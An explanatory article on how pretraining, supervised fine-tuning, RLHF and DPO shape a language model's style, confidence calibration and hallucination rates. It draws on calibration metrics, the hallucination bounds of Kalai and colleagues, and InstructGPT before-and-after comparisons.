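# How pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and human feedback shape a language model's style, confidence and factual reliability

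## The three training stages and how confidence and factual reliability are measured

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers build the assistant in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a vast body of text, much of it from the web, and becomes the base model. All later training is called post-training. Classic post-training has two parts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) pushes it towards answers that people are likely to prefer. Any of these stages can change the assistant's style, confidence and factual reliability.

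Suppose someone asks three versions of one model for the date of birth of Ilse Marwede, a little-known botanist. (Marwede and the replies are invented for illustration.) The base model might treat the question as part of a quiz and continue with more questions, such as "Where did Marwede study? Which fern bears her name?" After SFT, the model might reply "14 March 1871." After RLHF, it might reply, "Great question! Ilse Marwede's date of birth is **14 March 1871**. Would you like to hear about her work on ferns?" If the true date is 3 May 1884, the last two replies make the same mistake in different styles.

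Real base models continue text in this way. In an example from the University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), Ministral-3-8B-Base, a small model from the French company Mistral, responded to the prompt "List three causes of World War I." with a fragment of a homework-help site, including user IDs and timestamps. Researchers who want usable answers from a base model therefore often put a few worked examples before the question. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), when they compared it with InstructGPT, the assistant they had made from it.

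### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters, written $\theta$, to make this sum small:

$$L_{\text{pretrain}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss, usually called next-token cross-entropy, adds up the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident wrong predictions increase the loss sharply.

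What counts as a miss depends only on the documents. If a web page prints the wrong year for Marwede, the loss on that page falls when the model predicts that year. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a related example: developers may want a model to represent a misconception that half of all people hold, but not to assert it in half of its answers.

SFT keeps the loss and changes the data. Each training item now consists of a prompt and a good answer, and a mask $m_t$ restricts the sum to the answer:

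$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The mask equals 1 for tokens of the assistant's answer and 0 elsewhere. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), a paper on training research agents, uses this form and sets the mask to 0 for instructions and text that tools return. The model still receives the prompt as part of $x_{<t}$ but is not trained to write prompts.

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote the example answers, and the SFT data covered some 13,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model for sixteen passes through this data. After the first pass the model began to overfit, meaning its loss on examples held back from training got worse. They continued because further passes still improved human ratings of the answers, even as the loss increased.

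### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Comparing two answers is often easier than writing a good one, and RLHF builds on such comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the idea's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

The procedure starts with people ranking answers. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. They then trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single score $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

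$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of two points 88%. Writing $y_w$ for the answer that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ for the one that lost, training minimises

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

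which is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the labeller's actual choice. The result can be no better than the choices behind it. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Where criteria conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in the training labels, and they gave priority to truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

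Reinforcement learning then changes the language model itself. The model, now written $\pi_\theta$, generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, in the case of InstructGPT) makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

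that is, the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the drift: it takes answers from the new model and averages the logarithm of how much more probable they have become. The number $\beta$ sets the price. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having a penalty at all. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it saw in training, and without a restraint the model may collapse onto a single high-reward reply. Ouyang and colleagues added a further term that rewarded InstructGPT for still predicting pretraining text well, because plain RLHF had lowered its scores on some standard language tests.

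This objective includes no check of Marwede's birthday against a source. A wrong date lowers the reward only if labellers tended to notice such errors and the reward model learned to give answers containing them lower scores.

### Variants and current pipelines

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on the same comparisons but needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop. It rests on the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The best model gives each answer its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the total is one. With $\beta = 0.5$, for instance, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 7.4. Solved for the reward, the equation gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of new probability over old, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term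 cancels when two answers to one prompt are compared, which leaves a loss without any explicit reward:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\big]$$

Here $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the change in the logarithm of an answer's probability since DPO began. Each training step widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, and the steps are largest on pairs the model currently orders wrongly.

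Reinforcement learning with checked answers, also called RL with verifiable rewards, replaces human preferences with a test. In *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, the objective is again reward minus a drift penalty, but the reward is 1 if the answer passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails. The check may compare a mathematical result with the known solution or run a program against a set of tests. For the Marwede question, 3 May 1884 would earn 1 and any other date 0. But the check is not always exact. *Marco DeepResearch* uses one language model to judge every answer and sends the doubtful cases to a second.

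Developers in 2025 and 2026 use these methods in sequence. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is the easiest to follow because the institute released the data and intermediate versions from every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens that favour mathematics, code and question answering, then a phase on long documents. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with checked answers follow in that order. One branch, Olmo 3 Think, learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. Another, Olmo 3 Instruct, answers directly, and its preference data favours short replies. A third, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. *Marco DeepResearch* uses a shorter sequence, SFT then reinforcement learning, with no preference stage.

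This makes it harder to attribute an effect to a single stage. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into midtraining, so Olmo 3 Base had already trained on assistant-like text before post-training began. Comparing that base model with the finished assistant will miss whatever midtraining contributed to the assistant's style.

### Style, confidence and factual reliability

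Style covers tone, length, layout and forms of address. In the Marwede illustration, style includes the compliment, the bold type and the offer to continue. A change in style can leave both the facts and the underlying probabilities unchanged.

Factual reliability concerns whether statements are true, and studies measure different aspects of it. Ouyang and colleagues' hallucination rates measured how often the model added information in tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text. For claims about the world, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether a model's answers are true. They used the term "truthfulness" rather than "honesty" because assessing honesty would require comparing an answer with the model's beliefs, which they had no way to determine.

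Confidence is harder to pin down, because there are several ways to extract it from one model.

*Token probability* comes directly from the network. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which researchers often adjust for length because each extra token lowers it. This measure works well when a single token determines the answer, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test. It works less well in free text, where "14 March 1871" and "Marwede's birthday is 14 March 1871" have the same meaning but different probabilities.

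*Sampled confidence* deals with that problem by repeating the question. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) have a model answer the same question many times with its ordinary randomness switched on. A second language model reduces each reply to a short standard answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into one group. The largest group is treated as the model's answer, and its share of the replies is the confidence.

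*Stated confidence* is the confidence an answer expresses, either as a number ("I am 80% sure") or in words such as "probably". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, treat hedging and refusals as a separate, behavioural signal. They also point out that users see only the text, not the model's internal probabilities.

These measures can disagree within a single model. Of ten sampled replies to the Marwede question, three might give 14 March 1871 and the other seven might each give a different date, so the sampled confidence in 14 March 1871 would be 30%. Yet all ten replies might open with "Certainly". A finding that some stage of training "makes models overconfident" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of confidence the researchers measured.

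### Calibration and its measures

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. If it gives ten answers with 90% confidence and six are right, its accuracy on that group is 60%, and it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Calibration is a property of a group of answers, so it cannot be judged from a single one.

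A reliability diagram plots each group's confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. If a model is perfectly calibrated, its groups lie on the diagonal. All overconfident groups fall below the diagonal, including the group just described, which has 90% confidence and 60% accuracy.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

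$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose the same model also gave thirty answers at 50% confidence and got twelve right. The gap for these answers is 10 points, so ECE is a quarter of 30 plus three quarters of 10, or 15 points. The result depends on how the answers are grouped, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of groups.

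Another limitation of ECE is that a model can bring it to zero by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer, which doesn't help users decide which answers to trust. To measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and separation, and lower is better.

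The table applies all of these to the same forty answers, eighteen of them right, and varies only the confidence attached to them.

| Confidence on the forty answers | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on ten, 50% on thirty | 45% | 15 points | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| 60% on the same ten, 40% on the thirty | 45% | 0 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| 45% on all forty | 45% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

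Lowering the confidence scores from 90 and 50 to 60 and 40 removes the calibration error but leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A training stage could therefore ruin a model's calibration but preserve the information about which answers are more likely to be wrong, and rescaling the scores would then fix the calibration. If AUROC also falls, rescaling cannot recover the lost information.

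Developers seldom publish these figures. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 was an early exception, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They offer the review as an illustration, not a full survey, but it suggests that evidence on the calibration of current models will have to come mainly from researchers who run their own tests.

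### Accuracy, errors and abstentions

A model can also decline to answer, and then its error rate is no longer 100% minus its accuracy. Three rates, which add up to 100%, describe the result: the share of questions answered correctly (accuracy), answered wrongly (error rate) and left unanswered (abstention rate).

Suppose the model from the table replies "I don't know" whenever its confidence is 50% or less. It now answers ten of the forty questions and gets six right. Accuracy drops from 45% to 15%, abstention rises from zero to 75%, and the error rate falls from 55% to 10%. A leaderboard based on accuracy alone would rate the model far worse than before, even though it now makes four false statements instead of twenty-two.

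A "hallucination rate" could be the share of all questions answered wrongly or the share of given answers that are wrong. If a model answers 10 of 40 questions and gets four wrong, the first rate is 10% and the second is 40%. Varying the confidence threshold produces an accuracy–rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against how many questions the model declines. With an AUROC near 0.5, the curve is almost flat, and a model that abstains more often gives fewer wrong answers only because it answers fewer questions.

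## Theory: what each training objective rewards

Mathematics can show how often a model that met its training objectives perfectly would make false statements, and how its confidence would relate to its accuracy. These results rest on simplifying assumptions, some of them strong.

### Why pretraining leads to false statements

A model that predicts web text well will repeat some of the falsehoods in that text. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that pretraining pushes models towards errors even if every training document is true. They published a first version of the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

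Their starting point is that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. Take all the plausible texts of some kind and divide them into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Now build a test in which half the items are valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in real text, and the other half are errors chosen at random. The task is to label each item valid or invalid, and Kalai and colleagues call it the "Is-It-Valid" problem. Any language model can serve as the classifier: label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. The main theorem links the two tasks:

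$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The left side is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items it mislabels. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The correction $\delta$ is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of real text above it. Kalai and colleagues treat $\delta$ as a weak measure of miscalibration.

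The factor of two arises because the test is half valid items and half errors. Suppose 30% of real text falls below the threshold. The model mislabels all of it, which adds 15 points to the misclassification rate because valid items are only half of the test. If $\delta$ is zero, 30% of the model's own output must also fall below the threshold. Valid texts can account for very little of that output, since there are only $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be errors, twice the 15 points. Each error above the threshold also adds more than twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate, because it makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test but more than $1/|E|$ of the model's output.

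A version of the theorem with prompts covers questions such as the one about Ilse Marwede. Suppose the training data never mention her birthday and the question is only about the day and month. Without that information, the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold, which is 1/364 because 364 dates are wrong. The model therefore labels every date invalid, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the test. There are two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the lower bound on the error rate is $1 - 2/364$, or 99.5%. The true error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

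A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. If real text gives the date, the model's output has nothing in common with real text, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound drops below zero.

### The singleton rate

Counting the facts that appear only once in the training data gives an estimate of how often a model will face questions like this. Suppose a corpus contains 100 birthday statements. Eighty concern ten famous people, and the other 20 concern twenty people who each come up once, so the singleton rate is 20%. By a rule that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of a sample that occurs exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. About 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would therefore concern people missing from the corpus. Questions about these people cause the errors.

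For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here sr is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. For birthdays, the term with $|E_c|$ lowers the bound by about half a percentage point. The term with $N$ lowers it by another half point if there are a billion examples, but by 12 points if there are only a million. With a singleton rate of 20% and a billion examples, a calibrated model would therefore get at least 19% of birthday questions wrong, if users ask about people in the same proportions as the corpus mentions them. The bound can't be made much stronger, because Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that produces a calibrated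 model with an error rate close to the singleton rate.

Capital cities appear so often in training data that their singleton rate is near zero. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that models must make errors about them, and models rarely do. But a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy. Books and articles tend to appear in many catalogues, reference lists and CVs, yet models have often invented references. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause, since a network has to store an enormous number of titles along with everything else. Other errors occur because the model represents text in a way that suits the task badly. Kalai and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, when there is only one, because it receives tokens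 rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that spells the word out before answering, counts correctly.

Kalai and Vempala had already derived a bound from facts that appear once, which they called "monofacts". Their model had no prompts or abstentions. It assumed that false statements far outnumber true ones and that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The later theorem adds prompts and abstentions. It keeps the idea of arbitrary facts, meaning that each question has one right answer, which is random and independent of the answers to all other questions.

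The independence assumption matters more than the assumption of clean data. Falsehoods in the corpus would probably raise the error rate, so a lower bound that assumes perfect data is cautious. But if a person's name, profession or home town carries some information about the answer, a model can make fewer errors than the theorem allows. The independence assumption nearly holds for birthdays but not for birthplaces. Kalai and Vempala concede that real-world complications might lower the minimum error rate, for instance because documents contain several related facts.

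### Why pretraining favours calibration

Both theorems become weak if $\delta$ is large, so the argument needs a reason to expect pretrained models to be calibrated. Kalai and colleagues derive one from the loss. If we multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by some factor and rescale so that the total is one, the size of $\delta$ equals the rate at which the loss changes as the factor moves away from 1. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small adjustment would therefore reduce the loss, and training favors such adjustments.

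Nakkiran and colleagues use the same reasoning for sampled confidence. Suppose that, on questions where a model has 70% confidence in its main answer, that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average loss on these questions, counting only whether the main answer is right, is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

If the model lowered its confidence to 60%, the loss would fall to 0.673, the lowest value possible at that accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should make such an easy improvement.

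The adjustment is difficult because a language model outputs one token at a time, and an answer that means "Paris" may begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The". To make all such answers slightly less likely, the network has to change its probabilities from the first token on. This requires some internal estimate of what its answer will mean before it has written any of it, but not an estimate of whether that answer is right.

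Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model has perfectly calibrated sampled confidence if and only if no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They also prove that if a network can already estimate, at each point in an answer, how likely it is to end up at its main answer, adding a small circuit to it is enough to represent the adjustments. Two steps remain conjectures: that an adjustment that is easy to represent is also easy to learn, and that pretraining makes all the improvements that are easy to learn. Earlier work only partly supports the second conjecture, with proofs about somewhat different training procedures.

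The theory predicts that a base model will be calibrated when it answers trivia questions directly, in one word or a full sentence, but may lose calibration when it reasons at length before answering, because it often cannot predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. Nakkiran and colleagues' measurements broadly agree with both predictions. The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text, so the researchers would not expect it to hold for TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model can give the same false answer to such a question every time, and as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, any check based on agreement between answers can miss errors this consistent.

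SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so the same argument applies, except that the model is now trained to match the example answers. If those examples always give an answer, a model that matches them will give one too, even when it has no information.

### How a calibrated model can still hallucinate

A calibrated model can be wrong most of the time. If it gives one hundred answers with 30% confidence, calibration requires seventy of them to be wrong. In the Marwede example, each date has a sampled confidence of about 0.3% and is right with about that probability, so the model is calibrated even though almost every reply is false.

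In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Comparing the replies would have revealed the model's uncertainty, but each reply gave only a date. A reader sees only one reply, which may give no sign of the other 364 possible dates.

A model that predicts text well can still make false statements when it generates text. Kalai and Vempala illustrate this with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, and a model predicts well if it spreads its probability sensibly over "sandwich", "salad" and other words. But if the same model writes whole sentences of this kind about named people, nearly all of them will be false.

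The word "calibration" also has more than one meaning in this literature. Nakkiran and colleagues compare confidence in an answer with accuracy. Kalai and colleagues compare the model's output with the distribution of training text, at a single threshold. If an assistant answers only the questions it can get right 95% of the time, does so with 95% confidence, and otherwise replies "I don't know", it is well calibrated in the ordinary sense. But its output differs greatly from web text, so its $\delta$ may be large. When Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", they mean that such models should depart from the training text. An assistant can do this, and avoid hallucinating, without overstating its confidence.

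### Why reinforcement learning can sharpen confidence

DPO relies on the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, which takes only a few lines to derive. For a single prompt, write $\pi(y)$ for the new probability of answer $y$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the old one. The quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The reward $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so it can move inside the logarithm:

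$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

Let $Z$ be the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all answers, and define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Training cannot change $Z$, and the divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so the best model is $\pi^*$.

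Suppose the starting model splits 60/40 between two answers and the reward model scores the more probable one a point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds rise from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^2$, or about 11, and the split becomes 92/8. If this happens on many questions and the starting model was calibrated, its more probable answer is right on 60% of them. Training raises the sampled confidence in that answer to 92% but leaves its accuracy at 60%, so the calibration error grows from zero to 32 percentage points.

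The outcome depends on which answers the reward favours. In the table, one of the two answers is always right, the gap is still one point, and $\beta$ is still 0.5.

| Answer with the higher reward | Confidence in the main answer after training | Main answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 60% |
| The one that was already more probable | 92% | 60% |
| The one that was less probable | 83% | 40% |
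| The right one, on every question | 88% on average | 100% |

A reward that always tracked the truth would leave the model slightly underconfident. The model becomes overconfident when the differences in reward between answers are larger than the evidence justifies.

Sharpening also helps users who ask only once. At 60/40, a single reply is right 52% of the time, because the model sometimes gives its second choice when its first is right. At 92/8, this rises to 58%. A developer who measured only single-reply accuracy would see an improvement and might miss the damage to calibration.

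Some of that damage is easy to repair. If the reward always favours the more probable of two answers by the same amount, every confidence score rises by the same formula. The order of the scores stays the same, so rescaling can restore calibration. But if the reward gap varies with length, tone or another feature unrelated to accuracy, the order changes and rescaling is not enough.

The formula applies to wording as well as facts. If the starting model is equally likely to give a hedged or a confident version of the same answer, and the confident version scores one point higher, the confident version will make up 88% of replies after training, whether or not the answer is true. The formula cannot show whether real reward models prefer confident wording. Real training runs also stop short of the optimum, and a network cannot set its probabilities for every question separately, so the formula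 is a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size.

### Why common grading schemes reward guessing

Most public benchmarks and reinforcement learning with checked answers give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever $p$ is above zero, even if the model picks a random date for someone's birthday.

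A penalty of $L$ points for each error changes the calculation. The expected score for answering is now $p - (1-p)L$, which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, a 1-point penalty for errors makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence. Penalties of 3 and 9 points raise the threshold to 75% and 90%. Instead of subtracting a penalty of $L$, a grader can create the same incentive by giving $L/(1+L)$ points for "I don't know" and none for errors.

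The forty questions used earlier to illustrate calibration show the effect. The model had 60% confidence on ten of them and got six right. It had 40% confidence on the other thirty and got twelve right. The table gives its total score under different penalties, with the best policy in bold.

| Error penalty $L$ | Confidence needed | Answers all forty | Answers only the ten | Answers none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
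| 0 | above 0% | **18** | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | above 33% | **7** | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | above 50% | −4 | **2** | 0 |
| 3 | above 75% | −48 | −6 | **0** |

The optimum for reinforcement learning shows how such grading would affect a model in training. Suppose the model's guesses on a type of question are right 20% of the time, and it starts out guessing and abstaining equally often. With no penalty for errors and $\beta = 0.2$, the best policy multiplies the odds of guessing by $e^{0.2/0.2}$, or about 2.7, so the model guesses 73% of the time. With a penalty of 1, a guess has an expected score of −0.6, and the model guesses 5% of the time.

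Kalai and colleagues argue more broadly that accuracy scores encourage guessing throughout the field because developers use them to choose data, algorithms and models. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. They also compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

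This part of the argument is less certain than the arithmetic. A 1-or-0 reward used in training affects the model directly, whereas a leaderboard affects it only through the decisions of developers, who may also weigh user complaints, internal tests and separate measures of hallucination. The survey of benchmarks shows that the incentive exists, but it doesn't measure how strongly developers respond to it.

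Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself, which they call an "open rubric", and doing so in existing benchmarks instead of adding new ones. A model could then guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Their test of four frontier models suggests that this would stop accuracy scores from penalising a method that reduces errors. They acknowledge that users rarely state how serious a mistake would be, so a test without a stated penalty is closer to ordinary use.

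### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some theorists describe hallucination as unavoidable, as in the title of *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025). Kalai and Vempala also say in their title that calibrated models "must" hallucinate, but they warn in the paper against reading this as a claim about all models. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues gave the counterexample of a system that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

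The counterexample refutes the general claim, but the system it describes can answer very little. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that, for some subjects, there is a strict limit on how much a system can answer without ever making a false statement. In a sufficiently rich formal theory of arithmetic, no computer program that always replies can answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the others. If such a program never errs, it must therefore abstain on some questions that have a provable answer. This limit does not apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone. The result concerns the worst case and does not estimate how often a chat assistant will be wrong. It also has no bearing on Marwede's birthday, which a system could look up in a table.

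Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, criticise the focus on calibration. Within Kalai and Vempala's framework, they show that bad calibration alone does not prevent a model from hallucinating. The important quantity is the "innovation rate", the probability that the model produces a statement absent from its training data. If at most $K$ statements are true and there are $|U|$ unseen ones, the expected hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate times $1 - K/|U|$. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements produces mostly false ones, and a model that concentrates on a single unseen statement has almost certainly picked a false one. A model can avoid hallucination completely only if it never goes beyond the statements in its training data.

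This severe restriction follows from the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rule can produce a correct sum that appears nowhere in its training data. Das and Srivastava also point out that feedback on outputs may reduce hallucination without stopping innovation. Their framework doesn't include such feedback, but post-training can supply it.

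*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) finds a related trade-off in a more abstract setting, where a "language" is any set of valid strings and an algorithm must learn to generate them from examples. Allowing a higher rate of invalid strings strictly enlarges the range of languages that algorithms can handle. Abstention and narrower coverage can therefore reduce errors, but they also limit what a system can do.

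Developers may be unwilling to penalize confident errors more heavily. OpenAI called this change a "straightforward fix", but Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports that Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, disagrees. Xing argues that it could greatly increase costs, and that users may abandon an assistant that often admits it cannot answer.

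## Comparisons of the same model before and after each stage

A direct way to study a training stage is to give a model the same questions before and after it. Researchers can do this whenever a developer has released both versions. OpenAI has published such comparisons for two of its models, InstructGPT and GPT-4.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, described it as more truthful than GPT-3. In the same post OpenAI gave results for the SFT model as well, with three model sizes combined:

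| | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT (after RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate when the answer should come from supplied text | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Answers suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

SFT cut the hallucination rate by four fifths, but the RLHF model's rate was more than twice the SFT model's. Using the 21% that Ouyang and colleagues report for InstructGPT in their paper makes the gap wider. On TruthfulQA, SFT made little difference, but the RLHF model scored twice as high as the SFT model. Suitability for a customer assistant is the only one of these measures that has much to do with style, and most of the gain in it came with SFT.

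Labellers still preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the largest SFT model's 73% of the time. They judged every kind of request, including stories and brainstorming, whereas the hallucination rate covers only tasks such as summarising. Together, the two results show that labellers can prefer a model's answers overall even when it hallucinates more on some tasks.

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT from a different SFT model than the one in the table. The model in the table had sixteen passes through the example answers, while the one used for RLHF had only two, with some pretraining text mixed in. Some of the nine-point gap in hallucination rate, between 8% and 17%, could therefore come from the lighter SFT rather than from RLHF.

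The paper's more detailed TruthfulQA results help explain why SFT had so little effect on this benchmark. An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. The next table shows the largest models, which received six example questions and answers before each test question.

| | True | True and informative | True but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28% | 25% | 3% |
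| SFT model | 52% | 27% | 24% |
| RLHF without pretraining text | 76% | 75% | 0% |
| InstructGPT | 71% | 69% | 2% |

The SFT model gave far fewer false answers than GPT-3, but nearly all of the improvement came from giving uninformative answers instead. After RLHF, informative true answers replaced almost all of the evasive ones. SFT therefore accounts for a large part of the progress on a test that counts only errors, but almost none on a test that counts only useful answers.

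The size of the RLHF gain is doubtful because other language models scored these answers and, according to the paper's acknowledgements, the automatic scores overstated the gains. Human judges found improvements that Ouyang and colleagues call "small but significant", though the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

After RLHF, the models could also abstain when asked. When instructed to answer "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the largest model with plain RLHF gave false answers to 12% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-3 and 34% for the SFT model. About half of its answers were true but uninformative. It rarely gave such answers without the instruction, so its usual readiness to answer was partly a default that a prompt could change.

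InstructGPT is a single case from 2022, and later results were less encouraging. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) observed that the usual SFT and reinforcement learning did not make models more accurate and often led them to state more false facts. They found causes in both stages.

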